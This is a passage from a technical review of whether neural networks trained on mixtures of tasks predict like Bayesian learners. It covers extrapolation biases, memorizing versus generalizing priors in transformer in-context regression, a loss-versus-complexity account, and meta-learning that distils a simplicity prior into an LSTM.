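One of the experiments favours the first view. Tong and colleagues trained five networks on the rules x + 1, 2x and x − 3 modulo 17, then gave them up to 64 examples of 2x − 1, the result of applying the three rules in turn. The examples contained 8% noise, so every history had positive probability and Bayes' rule gave a definite prediction. Each training rule agrees with 2x − 1 on at most one of the 17 possible inputs, so any mixture of the three has an average error of at least 16/17, or 94%. The networks' error was 96% both with one example and with 64. They did not infer 2x − 1, which has no weight in the intended prior, even though the examples made it plain.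 When Tong and colleagues had the same networks apply the three training rules in turn, the error fell to 0.8%.

### Where transformers miss a posterior that exists

More data could correct some of the failures that Müller and colleagues reported in 2024, but not others. In their 100 small networks, the prediction at 0.5 depended only on the random seed. Adding noise to the inputs made the networks agree more, partly because about one noisy input in 32,000 falls in the gap between 0.4 and 0.6. At a batch size of 1,024, that is about one input every 31 batches, which is enough for training to correct a bad prediction there repeatedly.

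The transformer that fell back on the nearest example shows a different kind of bias. Müller and colleagues made its context less probable by increasing the distance between the lines on which the examples lay. Copying the output of the nearest example is simpler than averaging over step functions, which Bayes' rule requires. An attention layer compares the query with every example and can put most of its weight on the closest match. Plausibly, this rule is among the first a transformer learns, and training overrides it only where the data favor another rule, but Müller and colleagues did not test this.

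Separately trained networks can make the same error. Müller and colleagues tested the eight best transformers from their search over training settings on sloped sine curves. All eight made the waves too high, and the error grew as the slope got steeper. The researchers attribute this to the architecture, because a quirk of one training run would not recur in all eight.

Their clearest case of an architectural limit is the transformer that cannot count identical tosses, and it involves common histories. With 99 equally likely biases from 0.01 to 0.99, about 9% of sequences of ten tosses are all heads. The correct prediction for another head is 0.66 after one head and 0.91 after ten. The network cannot follow this rise because the output of an attention layer is a weighted average,

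a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1.

If all n examples are identical, every v is the same and the output is v, whatever n is. Without information about position, later layers cannot recover the number of examples, so the network cannot reproduce the posterior's dependence on n. The averaging also makes the output independent of the order of the examples, which is correct for coin tosses. Both results follow from the averaging, so more training cannot change them.

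### How networks continue beyond their data

Researchers have identified several regular patterns in how networks extrapolate, and the best understood is linear continuation. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so its output consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. A network of such units is piecewise linear, and its output along any direction is a straight line after the last kink.

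Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the line begins almost at the edge of the training data. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variance. They also proved how quickly the slope settles for two-layer networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. At a distance of order 1/δ along any direction, the slope is within δ of its final value. Such networks therefore fail to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They learn a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover all directions, but not if, for example, one coordinate is always positive or never varies.

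Later work complicates this picture. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, derives quadratic rather than linear behaviour for unfamiliar inputs close to the origin. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, studied GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other, which suggests that a GELU network should diverge on only one side, but the network they measured diverged on both.

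Linear extrapolation can help or hurt a network's match to the intended prior, depending on which quantity the network extrapolates. For the two coins, the log odds are 1.39 times the excess of heads over tails, so they are linear in the counts. A network that computes these log odds internally and extrapolates them linearly will be right for counts it has never seen, but one that extrapolates linearly from counts to predicted probabilities will be wrong.

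Images and text often produce a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with log loss, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training set. They observed the trend on eight data sets, including one of product reviews, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. The exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network.

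Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the size of the signals inside the network. After training, the weight matrices of the later layers respond mainly to the few directions that familiar inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the constants that each layer adds, which in trained networks together produce roughly the best constant prediction. In networks that also predict their own uncertainty, the predicted variance rises on unfamiliar inputs. This fits a move toward the best constant prediction, which has a high variance, but not the simpler explanation that all the outputs get smaller.

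The training objective therefore affects predictions far from the data even when it makes little difference nearby. Kang and colleagues trained image models to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant predictions are 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a model that reverts to these values abstains. The models abstained more often as the images became stranger. Ordinary classifiers earned similar rewards on familiar images but almost never abstained on strange ones.

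The same network can show both linear growth and reversion to a constant. In the networks without bias terms that Kang and colleagues analyse mathematically, tripling an input triples the output, because every ReLU layer scales in proportion. If the input keeps its length but turns in a direction that the weights ignore, the output shrinks. The output for an unfamiliar history therefore depends a great deal on whether that history contains more of something familiar or something new.

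A third proposal is that transformers are biased toward functions of low sensitivity. For sequences of heads and tails, sensitivity is the number of single tosses whose reversal would change the output. A function that reports whether the number of heads is even has the highest possible sensitivity, since every reversal changes its output. A function that reports which side has the majority has zero sensitivity unless the count is close. The two-coin mixture predictor is similar to the majority function. After 50 heads and 50 tails, turning one tail into a head raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.76, while after 80 heads and 20 tails the same change makes no noticeable difference. The correct predictor is thus most sensitive when heads and tails are nearly equal. Training does not include such counts, and a network with this bias would change its prediction more gradually there.

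The evidence from the preceding experiments is indirect. Copying the nearest example fits a preference for low sensitivity, since a small change in the query usually doesn't change which example is nearest. In the language model Qwen3-4B, Tong and colleagues moved an instruction's embedding gradually along a line from "addition" to "subtraction". The log probability of the correct sum changed 5.6 times as fast in the middle half of the line as in the first quarter. The network was stable near the familiar instruction and then switched fairly abruptly, so its sensitivity was low around familiar inputs but not along the whole path.

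Symmetries built into an architecture, by contrast, hold exactly. Müller and colleagues note that a network whose output does not change when its input shifts will behave predictably on shifted inputs, even outside the support. For the two coins, the useful symmetry would make the output depend only on heads minus tails, regardless of the sequence's length. The network would then treat a tie after 100 tosses the same as a tie after two, which occurs in 32% of training sequences, and predict 0.5 after both.

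Other kinds of structure can also help networks extrapolate. Xu and colleagues studied networks that operate on graphs, with finding shortest paths as one task. The shortest distance to a node can be found by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge and taking the smallest sum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn the addition, a linear function that ReLU networks can extrapolate. They found that networks with suitable structure and training data predicted well on graphs of unseen sizes.

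Rocha and colleagues object that people supply all such structure in advance. They add that a prediction inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. For instance, a network with built-in rotational symmetry will handle a new angle exactly but may still extrapolate badly to a new distance. They also make the stronger, general claim that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is a reasonable condition for exact answers but too strict for practical purposes. Feder and Urbanke's transformers came very close to informed Bayes on relabelled sources, even though nobody had built the factorisation into them.

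All four patterns are biases towards simplicity, but they define it differently. Linear continuation adds no further bends, and reversion uses no information from the input. Low sensitivity limits how much the output can depend on any one token, while a symmetry reduces the number of inputs that count as distinct. These biases can conflict. If a network learns y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1 and then receives x = 3, continuing the line at the edge gives 5, reverting to the average gives 1/3, and copying the nearest example gives 1, while the true value is 9. A mirror symmetry would ensure only that the answers at 3 and −3 agree. Predicting a network's output on an unfamiliar history therefore requires knowing which kind of simplicity it is biased towards.

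The patterns are also easy to confuse with one another and with the intended prior. After 50 heads and 50 tails, for example, reversion to a constant and Bayes' rule both give 0.5 for the two-coin network. The coin of bias 0.4 is a better test, because informed Bayes ends up predicting almost exactly 0.2. A constant prediction of 0.212 would have produced the slightly lower regret that Feder and Urbanke measured for their transformer. If its predictions were near that value, they had moved only slightly towards 0.5, the direction that both reversion and low sensitivity would suggest. A straight line across the gap in the training counts would have given about a third. So even on counts that training almost certainly never included, this network stayed much closer to the intended prior than to any of the simple patterns.

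### Which histories more training reaches

Müller and colleagues expect biases from architecture and training to matter less as networks improve with scale, provided the network can represent the posterior. Their counting example shows why that condition is necessary. When the network meets it, their reply is sound for histories included in training, so the remaining disagreement is about which histories training includes.

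In the two-coin example, among a million training sequences of 100 tosses, the 0.2 coin will typically produce at most about 40 or 41 heads in any one sequence. Ten million sequences raise this to 42 or 43, and each further tenfold increase adds only about two heads. It takes some 60 billion sequences to expect even one with exactly 50 heads. More training therefore closes the gap, but extremely slowly, even though there are only 101 possible counts. If a history is improbable because of its exact tokens, and not just how many of each it contains, its probability usually falls exponentially with its length.

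Training can also improve a prediction without including the history itself, because all predictions share the same weights. A small gradient step with step size η changes the prediction at an input x by approximately

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ K(x,xᵢ)·ℓ′ᵢ, where K(x,xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ).

Here ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss at training example i, and the gradients are with respect to the weights. K measures how much the predictions at x and xᵢ depend on the same weights in the same way. If K is near zero for all the training examples, training barely changes the prediction at x. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) explains poor extrapolation this way. In one of its experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits recognised most printed digits fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. When K is large, training changes the prediction at x, but the updates stop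 once no errors remain on the training examples, even if the prediction at x is still wrong.

This would explain why Feder and Urbanke's larger transformers also did better on relabelled sequences. These require the same counting and the same map from counts to predictions as ordinary sequences, so improvements on ordinary sequences carry over to them. In this case, scale did reduce the network's own bias outside the training mixture.

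In other cases, more training data mostly improves the fit within the range of the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with 12-unit ReLU networks and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The largest error within the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly moved the kinks to better places inside the range. Outside the range, there were no data to place kinks, and the network still continued in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues also cite a study by Delétang and colleagues of 20,910 trained models, in which architecture class predicted whether a model would generalise outside its training distribution. For the architectures that failed, much more data and training time made no difference.

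A history with zero probability under the intended mixture never appears in data sampled from it, however large the dataset. Further training may still change the network's prediction on that history, because its weights are shared across histories, but no loss term trains the prediction towards a particular answer.

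## The view that the network weighs several priors

Most of the networks described so far came close to the lowest possible loss on their training mixture, so their predictions were in doubt mainly after rare or impossible histories. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found transformers that also missed the lowest loss on common histories. They trained the networks on a finite list of regression tasks. When the list was long enough, the networks predicted as if tasks outside the list were possible too. Their predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian predictor whose prior was wider than the one that generated the training sequences. On the third view, the output of such a network is a weighted average of the predictions of several Bayesian predictors with different priors, and the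 weights depend on the training conditions.

### Regression on a finite list of tasks

Each task in this experiment is a vector w of eight numbers. The inputs x are vectors of the same length, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outputs are y = w·x + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ² = 0.25. Each sequence contains 16 examples, and the network predicts each output from the examples before it. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a list of M task vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used one vector from this list, with new inputs and noise.

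They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor has the list as its prior, with equal weight on each vector, and estimates the task as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is the posterior weight of the vector wᵢ, calculated as for Pathak and colleagues' short lists. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training sequences. The generalizing predictor has the whole normal distribution as its prior. Its estimate is

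ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and y contains their outputs. This is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the estimate towards zero.

A one-dimensional case shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the list contains only the tasks w = 1 and w = −1, and the network receives the input 1 with the output 0.2. The memorizing predictor gives the first task a weight of 0.83 and estimates w as 0.66, while ridge regression estimates 0.16. After four such examples, the memorizing predictor gives the first task a weight of almost 1, while ridge regression estimates w as 0.19, close to the 0.2 that best fits the data.

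Gaussian noise makes every history possible, as in Müller and colleagues' regression tasks, so the memorizing predictor gives a definite answer even when the examples come from a task that is not on the list. A network that predicts something else would have a lower training loss if it gave that answer instead.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer did as well as the memorizing predictor on tasks from the list and badly on new tasks. With longer lists, it moved away from the memorizing predictor and towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences without adding tasks. For lists of up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra sequences brought the networks closer to the memorizing predictor, as one would expect when there are more sequences per task to learn from. From 2^15 (32,768) tasks onwards, they brought the networks closer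 to ridge regression, even on tasks from the list, where ridge regression has the higher loss. Even the shortest of these runs included 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of the 32,768 tasks.

The two priors are still quite different at this point. In eight dimensions, a typical new task vector has a length of about 2.8 and lies about 0.9 from the nearest of 32,768 listed vectors. Predicting with that nearest vector gives an average squared error of about 0.8, more than three times the noise variance.

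Perhaps the network could not store so many vectors precisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector on the list with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that gave the best predictions on new tasks. With 2^13 or more training tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred version of the memorizing predictor.

Too little training is another possible explanation, which they tested with a smaller network. When the list of training tasks was short, this network first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The turning point came later as the number of tasks M grew, in proportion to M^0.47, so four times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.9. Above 2^10 tasks, the network instead kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, even in runs of two million steps. This makes ordinary undertraining less likely,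 but no finite run can rule out a much later turning point.

Networks trained on long lists of tasks also seem to have found the same solution as those trained without a list. Raventós and colleagues averaged the parameters of a network trained on a finite list with those of a network that received a new task in every sequence. For lists of about 2^13 tasks or more, the averaged network's training loss was little higher than the mean of the two original networks' losses. For shorter lists, it was much higher.

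### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, over three orders of magnitude. Increasing it consistently lowered the threshold, but networks with more weight decay matched ridge regression less closely once past the threshold.

Larger capacity instead raised the threshold, at least in small networks. The threshold for a four-layer network was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and it rose when the network was given more layers or wider embeddings. Wider embeddings made no difference in the eight-layer network used for the main results. So a network with more capacity to store the list of training tasks is more likely to use that list as its prior, up to a point.

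The threshold rose slowly with task dimension, from roughly 2^14 in 8 dimensions to 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32. The number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, so the list covers the space less well in higher dimensions. With about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as the dimension rose.

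### Training tasks from part of the space

The new tasks in these tests came from the same normal distribution as the list. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied training tasks drawn from only part of the task space in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Their task vectors had ten dimensions and length one. In training, every vector lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, which confined the tasks to a cap on the surface of a sphere. At φ = 180°, the cap is the whole sphere.

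Without noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on caps of about 120° or wider did equally well at all angles, including 175° from the centre of the cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°. In noise-free tests with 2, 3 and 10 layers and with different task dimensions, the threshold stayed near 120°.

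In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap covers more than 99%, so the missing region is small, although its centre is 45° to 60° from the nearest training task. The change also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where a cap of that size covers only 75% of the sphere, so the result does not depend on nearly complete coverage.

The noise-free and noisy experiments test different kinds of history. Without noise, ten examples determine the task vector exactly. If that vector lies outside the cap, no source in the training mixture could have produced the examples, so the Bayesian prediction is undefined (0/0). A network trained on a wide cap still gives the correct linear continuation.

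With noise, Bayes' rule gives an answer for tasks outside the cap, but it is usually wrong. Goddard and colleagues point out that a predictor using a prior confined to the cap can do little better than choose the vector in the cap closest to the true task. For a task at 175° and a cap of 135°, that vector is 40° away, which gives an average squared error of about 0.47 on top of the noise. The transformers did much better because they did not follow this prior.

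Networks trained on narrow caps, by contrast, used their prior. With few examples in the context, they predicted tasks from the cap more accurately than ordinary least squares, which has no prior. The benefit of knowing the cap shrinks as the cap grows and as examples accumulate. In the noise-free case, it can help with only about the first ten of the fifty predictions in a sequence, because after that the examples determine the task. Learning the boundary of a wide cap therefore reduces the loss very little. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce the networks' behaviour. That prior cannot be confined to the sphere, because networks trained on caps of about 45° or more also handled task vectors shorter than one.

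They combined both kinds of restriction by training 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different widths. This produced three regions:

- With few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap only.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, they handled new tasks everywhere.

Success outside the cap depends on both the number of tasks and the width of the cap, since the boundary for success runs diagonally across the diagram. Goddard and colleagues found similar changes with classification and with small nonlinear functions, at angles between 60° and 135°. They also cite a 2025 study by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on task vectors orthogonal to all those in training. A network can evidently learn a wider prior than its training tasks require, but there are limits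 to how much wider it can be.

### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network would adopt a prior that gives it a higher training loss. It treats training as Bayesian updating, with the memorizing and generalizing predictors as the hypotheses. The simpler predictor starts with the higher prior probability, in line with the general bias of networks towards simple functions. Training sequences then provide evidence for whichever predictor gives them the higher probability, which is normally the memorizing predictor because the sequences come from its list.

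If v is the probability of the memorizing predictor after training, the network's prediction for the next token x after a history h should be

v · P_mem(x|h) + (1 − v) · P_gen(x|h).

Wurgaft and colleagues derive a formula for the log odds η = ln[v/(1 − v)] after N training steps:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

The first term is the evidence. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training sequences is than the generalizing predictor's. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same evidence from every sequence, so its total would grow in proportion to N. Neural networks learn less efficiently, and the gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks as A/N^α. Summing this over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and γ collects the constants.

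The second term penalizes complexity. It depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a predictor. In algorithmic information theory, such a program has a prior probability of about 2^(−K). Program length may be a poor guide to what a transformer can easily learn, so Wurgaft and colleagues raise K to a power β. No algorithm can compute K in general, so they estimate it by compressing the predictor's source code together with any table of numbers it needs. The memorizing predictor's table grows with the list, but the generalizing predictor doesn't need the list.

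As an example with invented numbers, suppose the generalizing predictor compresses to 2,500 bits and the memorizing predictor, with its list of 64 tasks, to 22,500 bits. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.693 × (150 − 50) = 69.3 nats. If ΔL is 0.05 nats, γ = 10 and α = 0.5, the evidence is 0.5 × √N.

| Training steps | Evidence (nats) | Log odds η | Weight v on the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
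| 10,000 | 50 | −19.3 | 0.000000004 |
| 16,900 | 65 | −4.3 | 1.3% |
| 19,200 | 69.3 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 75 | 5.7 | 99.7% |

The network generalizes for most of this period and then switches fairly quickly to its list. The switch occurs when the evidence equals the penalty, at

N* = [ ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ · ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α)).

A list four times as long needs a table of 80,000 bits instead of 20,000, which raises the penalty to 164 nats and delays the switch to about 108,000 steps. A longer list also makes the two predictors more alike. If this lowers ΔL to 0.02, the switch comes at about 676,000 steps, about 35 times as many as with 64 tasks.

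This view would explain why networks sometimes learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability, which Singh and colleagues described in 2023 as the transience of in-context learning. It would also explain the apparent threshold in list length, because on long lists the switch may need much more training than the networks received.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings, training transformers in each on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. One was linear regression, much as in the 2023 experiment. In another, the tasks were urns containing balls of several types, and the network had to predict the type of the next ball drawn. Here the memorizing predictor averages over the urns on the list. The generalizing predictor gives type k a probability of (nₖ + 1)/(n + m), where m is the number of types and nₖ of the n balls drawn so far are of type k.

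In the third setting, classification, the network was given noisy items with labels in the context and had to label another noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor relies on the labels from training and ignores the context, while the generalizing predictor copies the labels of similar items in the context.

For each combination of context length, task dimension and network width, they fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of list length and training time and held back the rest. Over 72 fits, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions in regression. Its average agreement with the networks was 92% in classification, and its average rank correlation with their predictions for the urns was 0.97. The calculated weight v also correlated at 0.98 or more with a measure of how close the network was to each predictor, which they had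 not used to fit the formula.

The formula also predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. The urn experiments support this, with runs of 100,000 steps for lists of up to 128 urns, 2 million for 256 and 10 million for 512. For the two longest lists, the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula predicts.

Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width, which means a smaller penalty for complexity. This is consistent with the 2023 study, in which Raventós and colleagues found higher thresholds when they enlarged their small network.

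However, much of the formula's accuracy depends on its fitted exponents. In the example above, β = 1 would give the standard prior of algorithmic information theory, and the switch would come after about 770 million steps instead of 19,200. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β from the formula, it penalized complexity far too heavily, and when they removed α, it predicted memorization much too early. The results therefore support a trade-off between loss and some measure of complexity, but they give little evidence that this measure is program length.

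In three classification conditions, the compressed sizes gave the wrong result. The networks memorized short lists more readily than the formula predicted, and Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five to restore the fit. They acknowledge that using program length to estimate a predictor's complexity for a transformer is a crucial limitation. In another 2025 study, Carroll and colleagues reached a similar expression for the odds using a complexity measure that depends on the architecture, but they could not calculate the complexities of the two predictors directly.

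The analyst also chooses the two candidate predictors. A network early in training resembles neither, and may predict an average value whatever the context. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude this period, using a cut-off they set by judgement. Park and colleagues had identified four predictors for mixtures of Markov chains, so two would not be enough there. On long lists, the two predictors also give similar answers for training tasks, so almost any weight will fit.

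### Whether the threshold is permanent

The two accounts disagree about what happens beyond the threshold. Raventós and colleagues expect that, in the limit of unlimited training, the transition is sharp and networks above the threshold converge to ridge regression. The formula implies that the memorizing predictor eventually dominates for any finite list, because ΔL is then positive, although the time required can grow without limit.

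Wurgaft and colleagues argue that their own regression results refute the earlier claim. On lists of 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. Suppose the two predictors are 0.45 apart, and a network's distance from the generalizing predictor falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 0.50 to 0.40. On their relative scale, where 0 means generalizing and 1 means memorizing, the network moves from 0.06 to 0.14. Yet it has also moved closer to ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, as the earlier study reported.

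The measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is about extrapolation. A rising relative distance makes a late switch plausible but doesn't show that one will occur. With a constant learning rate, some of the networks levelled off well before reaching the memorizing predictor, contrary to the formula. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

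### Whether the weights change with the history

The formula makes v depend on the length of the list and the amount of training, but not on the history in the context. Full Bayesian updating would treat the history as evidence about the two predictors as well. If P_mem(h) and P_gen(h) are the probabilities they give to the history, the weight on the memorizing predictor would become

v(h) = v · P_mem(h) / [ v · P_mem(h) + (1 − v) · P_gen(h) ].

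Whether the weights on the two predictors are fixed or updated from the context matters most for unfamiliar histories. Suppose v is 99% after training, and the context comes from a new task and has a log-probability 10 nats higher under the generalizing predictor than under the list. If the weights are fixed, the network still relies almost entirely on its list. If they are updated, the odds become about 220 to 1 in favour of the generalizing predictor, and the network handles the new task well.

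A network that updated its weights in this way would be a Bayesian predictor with a single prior that puts a share v on the listed tasks and spreads the rest over the wider distribution. The third view would then be a version of the first with a different prior. Fixed weights generally don't correspond to any prior, because the network would not use the context to shift weight toward the predictor that was doing better.

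The published fits don't show whether the network updates its weights on the priors as it reads the context or keeps them fixed, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from training tasks and left its extension to new tasks for later work. A good test would use a network about halfway through the switch to the generalizing predictor. If the network updates the weights, it should do almost as well as that predictor on new tasks once the context is long enough, whereas with fixed weights its error should remain.

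Some earlier results suggest that networks do not update their weights on different priors as Bayes' rule requires. Müller and colleagues' transformer kept averaging a line and a sine when the examples should have ruled one of them out, as it would if its weights on the priors were fixed. After 256 tosses of the 0.4 coin, a network that started with a billionth of its weight on a prior over all biases and updated by Bayes' rule would predict close to 0.4. The regret of Feder and Urbanke's two-coin transformer instead fits a prediction near 0.2, so the transformer either gave the wider prior practically no weight or failed to update that weight.

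Neither version of the account covers histories that fit both priors badly. In the regression setting, the memorizing and generalizing predictors still give definite answers when the examples follow a curve rather than a straight line. But those answers are not based on experience with such data, and the formula for v does not predict whether the network will follow either predictor. Neither version covers the unusually long inputs that disrupted Pathak and colleagues' transformers, either.

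### Which prior is the intended one

In the two-coin example, the designer wanted the network to use the same prior that generated the training sequences. The two priors can differ when the training tasks are a sample, because the sequences come from a finite list of tasks that the designer usually draws to teach the network about a wider distribution. The transformers that behaved like ridge regression departed from the intended prior if it was the list, but followed it if it was the normal distribution, even though their training loss was higher as a result.

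Much of the disagreement over whether such networks are Bayesian is about which prior to use. Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call it approximately Bayesian, given a prior that favours simple predictors. Both describe a network that predicts like ridge regression, and their claims no longer appear to conflict once each prior is stated.

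One experiment gives some support to the idea that the network infers the wider distribution from the sample. Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, and found a threshold in the same range. Above it, the error on new tasks approached that of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. Ridge regression is not optimal for such tasks, so this is some evidence that the network learned more than a standard method that works for any linear task. However, they compared only the errors, which is a weaker test than comparing the predictions.

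The cap experiments also count against this interpretation. In the main tests, every sequence used a new task drawn from the cap, which was the designer's wider distribution. When the cap was wide, the networks still treated the whole sphere as possible. A finite list drawn from a cap therefore gives at least three candidate priors: the list, the cap and the space of all linear tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues include only the first two kinds in their account, because they define the generalizing predictor by the distribution that produced the list. A preference for simplicity could still explain the wider prior, since a least-squares formula is simpler than an average over a cap, but their account would need to include that prior as a third candidate.

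A designer may even have reason to generate training data from a different prior than the one the network will need. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the error of a simplified attention model when training and test tasks vary in different directions. Adding more distinct training tasks always reduced the error when the two sets of tasks were well aligned, but could increase it when they were poorly aligned. Training this model on the same distribution as the test was not always best.

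The practical advice also depends on which prior is intended. If the training tasks are the only possible tasks, as with two known coins, any weight the network gives to other tasks is an error, and greater capacity and longer training should help correct it. If the training tasks are a sample from a larger set, the same measures can make the network worse on new tasks, while more distinct training tasks and some weight decay should help. For language models, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear even how to divide the training text into tasks, so nobody can yet say how many there are.

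## Whether training can replace a network's own bias with a chosen prior

A designer can train a network on tasks drawn from a chosen prior. If this installs the prior, rather than only making the network good at those tasks, the network should keep using the prior on data the tasks did not cover instead of returning to its own bias. Cognitive scientists have tested this directly, because they want networks that can learn a language from as few examples as people need. They mostly train the weights a network starts learning from.

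### How meta-training chooses the initial weights

In-context learning leaves a network's weights fixed. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, the examples of a task change the weights instead. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior, then draw a training set and a test set of examples from that task.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training set with a few steps of gradient descent.
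3. Measure the copy's loss on the test set.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would have a lower test loss.

If the copy takes a single training step, its weights become

θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ),

where θ stands for the initial weights and α for the step size. Meta-training looks for the θ that gives the lowest average L_test(θ′) over all tasks. To learn a new task afterwards, the network repeats only the second step.

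The earlier result about log loss applies only partly to this procedure. The average test loss would be lowest if the trained copy always predicted as the mixture predictor does after the same training set, but there may be no starting point from which gradient descent produces those predictions. Meta-training can choose only the starting point, whereas a network that receives the examples as input can learn its own way of using them. Meta-training also measures the loss only after the number of descent steps it uses, so it does not constrain the copy's predictions after much longer training.

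### A simplicity prior over formal languages

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) used MAML to give a network a preference for simple formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The prior generates rules at random from a few operations, including joining, choosing, repeating and nesting strings, and synchronizing two parts of a string. Rules that need fewer operations have higher probability.

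McCoy and Griffiths drew 25,000 languages from this prior. The network was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. In each round, a copy of the network trained on 1 to 20 batches of ten strings and was tested on 1,000 more. They also tried transformers, but the distillation worked less well. Ordinary training on all 25,000 languages at once did much worse than MAML.

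For the final test, they used 56 languages kept out of meta-training. Yang and Piantadosi had used the same 56 in 2022 to test a Bayesian learner that searches explicitly for short rules. The score combines the share of the network's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language with the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produces. On average, the meta-trained network scored nearly as well as the Bayesian learner with the same number of examples. An LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

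However, the Bayesian learner uses Yang and Piantadosi's prior, not the one distilled into the network. McCoy and Griffiths drew 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, and 94.4% contained only one string, which makes that prior impractical for meta-training. They therefore designed their own. The Bayesian learner did worse with the new prior, and they report its results with the original. Similar scores thus show that both systems learn quickly, but not that the network weighs languages according to its own training prior.

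English is a harder test because it lies entirely outside the prior. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the meta-trained network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the standard network 19.75. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss per word, so the difference is 0.004 nats per word. With a thirty-second of the data and much smaller networks, the difference was 0.11 nats. The comment *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* disputes that these simulations show rapid learning of English.

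The benefits were clearer where English resembles the operations in the prior. The meta-trained network usually handled deep repetition better, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Its predictions also improved more when a sentence followed a copy of itself. On one set of sentence pairs, its advantage almost disappeared (0.733 against 0.732) when McCoy and Griffiths left out the pairs that tested repetition. This transfer is consistent with a distilled preference for such patterns, but a network that had only learned how to repeat and copy would show it too.

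### Preferences or mechanisms

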